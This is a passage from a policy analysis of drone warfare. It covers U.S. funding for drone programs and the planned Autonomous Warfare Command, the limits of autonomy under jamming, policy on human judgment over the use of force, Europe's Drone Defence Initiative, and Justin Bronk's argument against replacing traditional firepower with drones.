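CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* shows that Ukraine went much further. Ukraine kept its old system for buying tanks and missiles and built a separate one for drones, with its own budget and simpler rules. Almost 700 frontline units can buy approved equipment directly from manufacturers. American units have money for pay, operations and maintenance, but the services or the Pentagon buy their weapons. CSIS calls Ukraine a source of tested ideas and "not a one-to-one template". Still, an order to buy faster will have limited effect if the soldiers who know what they need have no money to buy it.

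By September 2025, the Pentagon had moved Replicator's drone effort to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command. DAWG puts more emphasis on software that can run on many kinds of cheap drone. It received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, roughly 240 times as much.

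Only $1 billion of that request was in the regular defense budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority and would provide the money only once. Defense One sees an advantage in this, because DAWG has too few contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit that much money in one year, and the bill would give it up to five. The risk is that the bill fails, which Breaking Defense considers increasingly likely. Marks said that DAWG would lose momentum if it did not get "something".

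In that case, the Pentagon considered cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones, according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. Justin Bronk of RUSI objects to this kind of trade and warns against replacing heavier firepower with drones.

In November 2026, Senate appropriators offered a much smaller but steadier sum. Their draft bill, summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, adds $3 billion for DAWG to the regular budget and spreads it across the services. That is about a twentieth of the administration's request but thirteen times DAWG's 2026 funding. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that manufacturers need predictable annual orders before they will invest in production. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of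 its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The case for predictable orders is strong for missiles, whose designs stay the same for years, but less clear for drones, because a force that commits to a design too early may end up with thousands of drones that no longer work against the latest jamming.

### A command with some powers of a service

In April 2026, Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) explains that this is a permanent joint organization inside one of the military's eleven combatant commands, and that creating one requires only the secretary's approval. By September 30, Hegseth was planning a twelfth combatant command instead, the US Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, according to Peniston's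 *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026).

Hegseth said Ukraine's lesson was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", not for any one type of drone. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the new command would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and would bring buying and operations together. A team called Project Agincourt, led by DIU director Owen West and Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, is preparing for the command.

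AutoWarCom would be organized differently from the USF, which is a branch with its own brigades. In the United States, the services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them. AutoWarCom would be a combatant command with some of a service's powers. Each American service would also set up a component command for it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Drone crews could thus remain soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines.

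Congress had considered a more radical change. Congressional officials told reporters in June that Ukraine's and Russia's drone branches had influenced the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. After what one official called a "very long, very spirited" debate, the committee chose a combatant command for drones rather than a new military service. The committee had learned from Replicator that buying drones doesn't settle who will turn them into trained units for commanders to use. Its bill would allow but not require the Pentagon to create the command, and both chambers would have to pass the provision for it to become law.

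That law matters because a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for AutoWarCom to begin operating, as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Project Agincourt is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by December 31 and nominate a commander by January 7. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. That might be enough to begin work, but he cannot delegate powers that only Congress can grant. The command's start-up funds also depend on reconciliation, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

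Even with the law and the money, AutoWarCom could conflict with the Ukrainian practice that Hegseth admires. Ukraine moved decisions down to frontline units, while AutoWarCom would gather scattered American programs under one headquarters. Marks wants more standardization too. He visited a Special Forces group that was using six to eight kinds of drone in one exercise, each requiring different skills, and concluded that it should use only one or two. This would simplify training and supply, but it would give the enemy fewer systems to learn to defeat. The military could standardize controls and software connections while still letting units change the drones. DAWG is already working on common control interfaces.

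### What autonomy has to overcome

Much of the American spending is meant to buy autonomy, which in Ukraine serves largely to counter jamming. Autonomy can keep a drone locked on its target when the video link fails, or let it navigate without a satellite signal by comparing its camera images with a map.

These functions are harder to build than they sound. CSIS's *Closing the Loop* cites Ukrainian military representatives who described American drones with autonomous features that had recently been tested in the United States. Operators quickly lost the drones over the forests of the Kharkiv region. The vision software struggled to identify objects or navigate above the unbroken green, and GPS jamming made this worse.

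CSIS does not say how many drones were lost or which models they were, and the account dates from around late 2024, so it is weak evidence about the newest American software but better evidence about testing. A drone that performs well over an Arizona range with a clear satellite signal has not been tested in the conditions where it needs autonomy. A former DIU program manager told CSIS that American drone makers can wait months for time on test ranges, and that electronic warfare tests are especially hard to arrange.

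Ukrainian operators told CSIS that each side often needs less than a week to find a way to trick the other's AI models. Tires on top of a tank, for instance, can confuse a system that has learned what tanks look like from above. Frequent updates can help. Oleksiy Babenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Vyriy Drone, said that one upgrade cycle could raise accuracy from 10 percent to 70 or 80 percent. This is a manufacturer's figure, and he credited training and soldiers' feedback as well as technical changes. Even so, it suggests that an American force would need engineers who can revise software during a war, even if the software was good at the start. The Carnegie Endowment likewise expects AI to spread less easily into physical autonomous systems than into intelligence analysis and decision support.

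### Human judgment over a swarm

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. It also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

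Defense One reports growing anxiety in Congress that the directive does not suit operations on DAWG's scale, and argues that keeping a human in the loop for thousands of drones is a "mathematical impossibility". That is too strong. If 1,000 drones each needed one 30-second strike decision, fifty people could make all the decisions in ten minutes, although this would be expensive and people working at that speed might approve almost anything.

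Communication is the harder problem. Each of those fifty people needs a working link to the drones, and the military wants autonomy because jamming can cut such links. Under heavy jamming, a commander may have to exercise judgment before launch by limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target. That level of judgment may be "appropriate" against warships in open water, but it is much less so near a town, where software that can misidentify a tank might also misidentify a bus.

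A House amendment proposed in 2026 would update Pentagon policy to cover AI that recommends targets or influences decisions to use force. The Senate committee's bill, proposed the same year, would create a central record of incidents and a review process covering human judgment, testing and prohibited uses. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, said that a human must remain the "final decider" and that Congress should put rules into law instead of relying on Pentagon policy alone. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over the company's efforts to restrict the use of its tools with autonomous weapons.

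### From Ukraine to the Pacific

Distance is the best reason to doubt that Ukraine's experience applies to a war with China. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, many times the range of most FPV drones, and American bases are much farther away. Fiber-optic cables cannot stretch that far. A drone that can cross such distances is more expensive because it needs more fuel, a larger airframe and better navigation. It also has to find ships that have moved since it took off. Hicks never thought large numbers of cheap systems would be enough by themselves, and Gallagher's concern for anti-ship missiles makes sense for the same reason.

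CSIS rejects the objection that drones for a war with China would be too different for Ukraine's experience to matter. It argues that combat anywhere reveals an enemy's technology and ingenuity in ways that tests cannot. This argument is convincing for methods such as testing under jamming and updating software quickly, but less so for particular countermeasures, because Russian jamming shows only part of what China might do.

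Ukraine's war at sea is a closer comparison than its FPV attacks. Ukrainian sea drones helped break Russia's blockade in the Black Sea, and Allen expects Replicator's most important results to be maritime. He said the Navy was on course to have probably the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. But Ukraine launches its boats from its own coast into a fairly small sea, while American boats would have to cross much more water or start from an ally's territory.

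Short-range drones could still matter a great deal to Taiwan's own troops. Chinese landing craft would come within reach of FPV crews on shore as they approached a beach. Those crews would need their drones and training before a war began, because resupplying an island under attack would be difficult. The Senate's draft bill includes $1 billion for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines, separate from its money for DAWG.

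## Europe's drone wall and the warning against replacing firepower with drones

Russia is the most likely enemy of NATO's European members. Several of them border it, and Russian drones have already crossed into their airspace. The European Commission wants them to build a common defense against drones. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at RUSI, also wants more defenses against drones, but he warns against buying masses of attack drones in place of artillery, missiles and aircraft.

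### From a border plan to a European program

States bordering Russia proposed a "drone wall" in 2024. The idea became urgent on September 10, 2025, when NATO jets shot down Russian drones over Poland. The National's *Europe to roll out drone shield next year* (2025) reports that 19 had crossed the border. Within hours, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a drone wall, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Later that month, drones entered Romania, three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew into Estonian airspace, and airports in Denmark closed temporarily after drones appeared nearby.

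The Danish incidents changed the plan. Daily Excelsior's *European defence ministers agree to press on with 'drone wall' project* reported that Poland's defense minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, pointed out that drones could be launched from a ship. A line along the Russian border would not stop those. *EU vows haste in 'drone wall' plan for eastern borders* (Höller, 2025) reported that companies were already competing for the work by the end of September. The plan the Commission published in October was open to every EU member and was renamed the European Drone Defence Initiative.

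### How the layers work

The European Commission's *Preserving Peace* (2025) describes a "multi-layered" system to detect, track and neutralize drones. It would link national networks so that countries can monitor the airspace and respond together. Governments would choose their own equipment.

The first layer of defense is sensors. Radar can miss a small drone that flies low, so defenders add cameras, microphones and receivers that pick up radio links. Jammers come next. They cost little to use, but they do not stop drones guided by fiber-optic cable or by their own cameras. Guns are also cheap to fire, but their range is short, so they are better suited to guarding a particular base or power station. Interceptor drones fly out to meet the attacker. Polish soldiers have practiced with the AS3 Surveyor, an interceptor that is part of the American Merops system (Adamowski, 2026, *NATO to launch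 counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*). Missiles reach farthest and can also stop aircraft and cruise missiles, so a well-run defense saves them for those targets whenever a cheaper layer can stop the drone.

The data links between countries matter as much as the weapons. If Polish crews can see Lithuanian radar data, they get several minutes' warning of a drone crossing Lithuania towards Poland, instead of none.

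A network of this kind mainly defends against long-range drones and drones launched near airports or military bases. It would not have saved the armored brigade at Hohenfels, which needed sensors and weapons that could move with its vehicles.

### The cost of an interception

Daily Excelsior called the shoot-downs over Poland "an expensive response to a relatively cheap threat". Kinzer's newspaper column *Drones are blowing up old assumptions about US foreign policy* gives general prices of $300 to $50,000 for a drone and $3 million for a Patriot missile. Even at $50,000 each, the 19 drones would have cost $950,000 in total, less than a third of the price of one Patriot.

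The actual cost was different because jets did the shooting. Air-to-air missiles generally cost less than a Patriot missile, but the jets are expensive to fly.

Firing a $3 million missile at one drone may be worth the cost if it saves a hospital or a parked fighter jet, but doing so repeatedly is hard to sustain. Nineteen drones a night for 30 nights would be 570 drones, worth at most $28.5 million at Kinzer's prices. Stopping each with one Patriot would cost $1.71 billion, and the defender would probably run out of missiles before it ran out of money. Bronk writes in Foreign Affairs' *America's Drone Delusion* that the United States is short of interceptor missiles and that most of its allies have a worse shortage.

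Interceptor drones could change the cost comparison. If one cost $15,000 and hit its target half the time, each drone stopped would cost the defender $30,000 on average, less than the most expensive drones in Kinzer's range. But the defender would need many crews, because a cheap interceptor can cover only a small part of a long border from one place.

### What Europe is borrowing from Ukraine

The Commission's plan borrows more from how Ukraine develops weapons than from how it organizes troops. It calls for Europe to link research with production and keep changing its designs, which it describes as learning "the Ukrainian way". Breaking Defense's opinion article *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war* (2026) similarly argues that visitors to Ukraine ask too much about which drone is best and too little about how the country adapts.

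The main channel is the EU-Ukraine Drone Alliance, an industry group with 18 founding members. The European Commission wants it to create joint ventures between Ukrainian and European companies. At its first meeting in September 2026, Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defense commissioner, called for "design cycles in weeks, not months", according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Ukraine join forces to fast-track drone defence innovation* (2026). The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Drone and Counter-drone Security* (2026) also proposes exchanges of pilots, engineers and maintenance staff.

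A joint venture alone gives no one a reason to build at scale. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), in a report for the London School of Economics, discuss a firmer bargain in which NATO countries would commit to binding defense contracts in exchange for Ukrainian expertise. A European army at peace can place the orders, but most of the frontline feedback will have to come from Ukraine.

### Who pays and who commands

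National governments will pay for most of it. Under the plan, they set the objectives, divide the tasks and allocate their own budgets, while the Commission acts as a "facilitator" that helps them find EU money.

The size of the EU's contribution is clearest in DECODER, a joint project to develop and buy drones and counter-drone systems. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) lists 26 EU countries, Norway and Ukraine as participants and estimates the cost at €3.5 billion to €5 billion by 2033. DECODER overlaps with the Drone Defence Initiative, though the proposal does not equate the two. EU ministers approved DECODER and four other defense projects on September 28, 2026, and each should receive about €60 million to get started, according to EUalive's *EU names first five joint defence projects*. That is 1 to 2 percent of DECODER's estimated cost.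 EUalive notes that approval makes a project eligible for EU funds but is not a purchase contract.

The Commission's plan leaves governments in control of their forces rather than putting the defenses under an EU commander, and it calls for close cooperation with NATO.

NATO has its own project, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* describes it as a network of sensors and drones that would track threats with help from AI. Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun of NATO's land command said on December 3, 2026, that it should have an initial counter-drone capability in 2027 (Teige, 2026, *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*). Eight countries will join first, including Latvia, which hosted trials in October to see whether equipment from different suppliers could work together. NATO also opened a marketplace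 in November to speed up purchases of counter-drone equipment (NATO, 2026).

The two efforts could easily duplicate each other, since many of the same governments belong to both. But the Commission's plan points toward a sensible division of work, with the EU helping to finance equipment and NATO making sure it connects.

### The first deadline and the objections

The Commission plans for the Drone Defence Initiative to have an initial capacity by the end of 2026 and a fully working system by the end of 2027. The Brussels Times' *European Commission wants drone defence system by end of 2027* describes the first stage as detection and the second as interception.

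The EU will probably miss the first date if initial capacity means a shared detection network. DECODER won approval only in September, and the Drone Alliance is accepting applications until January 15, 2027, according to Loupia's (2026) *L’UE lance l’Alliance des drones UE‑Ukraine*. NATO does not expect an initial capability from its more limited project before 2027 either. The Commission could still declare success by counting what countries such as Poland have bought for themselves, because its plan does not define "initial capacity".

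The outlook to 2030 is also poor. Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026) describes a confidential EU report which found that investment in counter-drone systems grew sixfold in 2025 but only a third of the programs would deliver by 2030. The report attributed this to fragmented buying and an industry that struggles to keep pace with drone technology. Großwald's *Signal No. 182 · Commission says 2030 defence readiness is at risk* (2026) reports that in November the Commission said its broader goal of being ready to defend Europe by 2030 was at risk, and set no date for its remedies.

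Critics had expected some of this. In January, a study for the European Parliament (2026) warned that uneven technology, uncertain money and differing national plans would limit what the initiative could achieve. The best reply is that the initiative meets a real military need, as the study accepted. Poland and the Baltic states need the equipment even if the common network is late.

The name "drone wall" drew a different complaint, since no defense stops everything and drones can come from any direction. It also caused confusion about the plan. The National, for example, described "a wall of drones patrolling across Europe". The Commission's new name does not suggest a solid barrier, but the old one still appears in headlines.

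The objection over national control is the hardest to answer. Governments do not want Brussels to run their defenses, and the Commission has assured them that they will make the decisions. But separate decisions produce the fragmented buying that the confidential report blames for delays. In 2007, EU members agreed to spend 35 percent of their defense investment jointly, but by the Commission's count they still spend less than 20 percent that way. DECODER may help if the 28 countries that signed it agree on common requirements and then place common orders, but without those orders they will have many incompatible systems.

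### Bronk's four reasons

Bronk's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (RUSI, August 2025) gives four reasons why NATO should not rely on large numbers of FPV and one-way attack drones to deter Russia.

Bronk considers Russia's defenses against drones the best in the world. Russian units at every level have jammers, adapted infantry weapons and short-range air defenses, and they cover vehicles and positions with nets and extra armor. Only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets. He accepts that drones still cause most Russian losses, but like OSW he credits part of their success to other weapons, including minefields, artillery, missiles and glide bombs (winged bombs that aircraft can release from a distance). If NATO bought drones instead of replenishing those weapons, the drones would be easier for Russia to stop.

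His second reason is that Ukraine's shortages made it so dependent on drones that Russia could concentrate on learning to fight them. Russia set up the Rubicon center for drone warfare in the summer of 2024, and by mid-2025 its forces were locating Ukrainian drone pilots and attacking them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. NATO would face an enemy with years of practice against drones and much less against a modern air force.

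Third, Ukraine has not turned its skill into strategic gains. It made over two million FPV drones in 2024, according to Zelensky, and aimed to make 4.5 million drones of all kinds in 2025. The drones helped prevent large Russian breakthroughs, but Russia kept gaining ground slowly. Bronk doubts that NATO could achieve more with far fewer drones, less experience and peacetime rules on testing and certification.

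His last reason is that NATO has a better option. Its air forces could destroy Russia's air defenses and then attack ground forces with guided bombs that cost $20,000 to $30,000 each. Ground troops would help by launching cheap decoys, jammers and one-way attack drones to distract Russian radars and use up interceptor missiles. Ukraine has used similar tactics to get ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, past Russian S-400 air defenses.

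### How well the reasons hold up

Bronk says that Russia, the better-armed side, uses even more drones than Ukraine, so an army does not have to be short of other weapons to want drones. This weakens the argument about shortages, although Bronk also notes in Foreign Affairs that artillery ammunition had become scarce on both sides.

The third reason also supports Bronk's argument less than he suggests. A smaller army that loses ground slowly may be getting excellent value from its drones. Judging that would require knowing how much ground Ukraine would have lost if it had spent the same money and effort on something else, which nobody can observe. Reports that Russia's advance slowed in 2026 weaken his argument somewhat, because he was writing when Russia was still advancing steadily. If drones caused the slowdown, it is evidence of their value in defense, but Russian losses or fortifications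 may explain part of it. Slowing an attacker also doesn't show that drones can help retake land, so Bronk's doubt on that point stands.

Four months later, Bronk explained Ukraine's losses more specifically in Foreign Affairs, arguing that drones cause most of the daily casualties but glide bombs do more to drive Ukrainians out of fortified positions. Russian aircraft drop hundreds of these bombs a week from more than 40 miles behind the front. Each weighs between 500 and 3,000 kilograms, more than a hundred times what an FPV drone carries. This is good evidence for airpower, and it fits his fourth reason better than his third because drones were never likely to stop this threat.

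The price of a guided bomb, like the price of a drone, understates what it costs to use. Defense News puts a drone at $500 and a bomb at about $25,000. At the 60 to 80 percent failure rate OSW gives for drones, each success takes $1,250 to $2,500 worth of drones, a tenth or less of the price of one bomb. The bomb can destroy a bunker or a factory that an FPV drone could not, and one jet can drop several in a flight. But the bomb's price leaves out the jet, the pilot's training and the campaign against air defenses that has to come first, so guided bombs are cheap only for a force that can already get its aircraft over the target.

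This argument therefore depends on whether NATO could win enough control of the air. Bronk cites Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran as an example of what airpower can do, though Russia's air defenses would be harder to defeat. He says Europe still needs urgent investment to succeed. If winning control of the air took weeks, ground troops would meanwhile fight much as Ukrainians do, and they would want FPV drones.

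### The American version of the warning

Bronk's Foreign Affairs essay, published in December 2025, applies the argument to China. His case rests partly on distance and partly on cost. A one-way attack drone with enough range would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, about what Replicator paid per system. Uncrewed jets that accompany fighters may cost $20 million to $30 million each. Bronk would rather buy more cruise missiles and decoys, because they can already do many of the same jobs and a force cannot afford to lose large numbers of drones at such prices.

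He also points to China, which has the world's largest drone industry but whose military is concentrating on crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. By 2030 it should have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters. It has around 60 modern radar aircraft to direct air battles, while the US Air Force has 16 old ones in working order. This gives his argument some support, but China can put drones second partly because its factories could produce them quickly in a war, and the United States has no such industry.

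The essay also creates a problem for Bronk's advice to Europe. If American airpower is shrinking and a war in the Pacific would need most of it, European air forces might have to break through Russia's defenses with much less American help. That makes investment in European aircraft and missiles more urgent, but also makes it riskier to leave ground troops waiting for them.

### Drones alongside other weapons

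Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at RUSI, takes a similar view. In Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield*, he calls drones an "enabler" that makes other weapons more effective. "The bit that flies is very easy to make," he says, but training pilots, getting drones to the right place and updating them in time are much harder.

When Watling gave that interview, artillery was by his estimate causing 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine, often with drones correcting its aim. OSW later estimated that drones caused nearly the same share of Russian casualties. So his description of drones as mainly artillery spotters is out of date, but the exercises in Estonia and Germany supported his point about trained pilots.

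Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told Defense News that NATO should use drones to strengthen what it already does well, including precision strikes and joint operations. He thinks those advantages will matter more than being the "second- or third-mover in the drone fight".

Advocates of fielding cheap drones in large numbers see more danger in moving late. The American Conservative's *The United States Is Losing the Drone Warfare Competition* quotes two former White House officials who say that no European military can mass-produce cheap, adaptable drones. Bronk cites much the same weakness as a reason to invest elsewhere. But a force that cannot make drones in peacetime will not suddenly be able to when its missiles run out, so the weakness is at least as good a reason to start building factories and training crews now.

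Their strongest argument is that the expensive weapons Bronk wants to buy are vulnerable to cheap drones. Kahn, Horowitz and Schwartz (2025), in *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield*, see recent Ukrainian and Israeli operations as a turning point because cheap, AI-enabled systems proved effective against traditional military equipment. In June 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in trucks and used them to hit bombers at bases deep inside Russia. NATO's jets also spend most of their time on the ground, so an air force could lose many of them to cheap drones before they dropped any bombs.

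Bronk can accept that and still defend his plan, because the remedy is to protect the bases. He calls counter-drone defense essential and says NATO armies should not enter a war with Russia without it. He and the Commission agree on this. Cheap interceptors around an air base would protect the aircraft that Bronk's plan relies on and save Patriots for the missiles that only they can stop.

The disagreement is over attack drones. Although "wall" suggests only defense, the Drone Defence Initiative also includes drones for precision strikes on ground targets. Bronk would support buying some of them to help aircraft and artillery get through Russia's defenses, but would object if governments paid for them by ordering fewer shells, missiles or bombs. The Commission's plan leaves that choice to each government.
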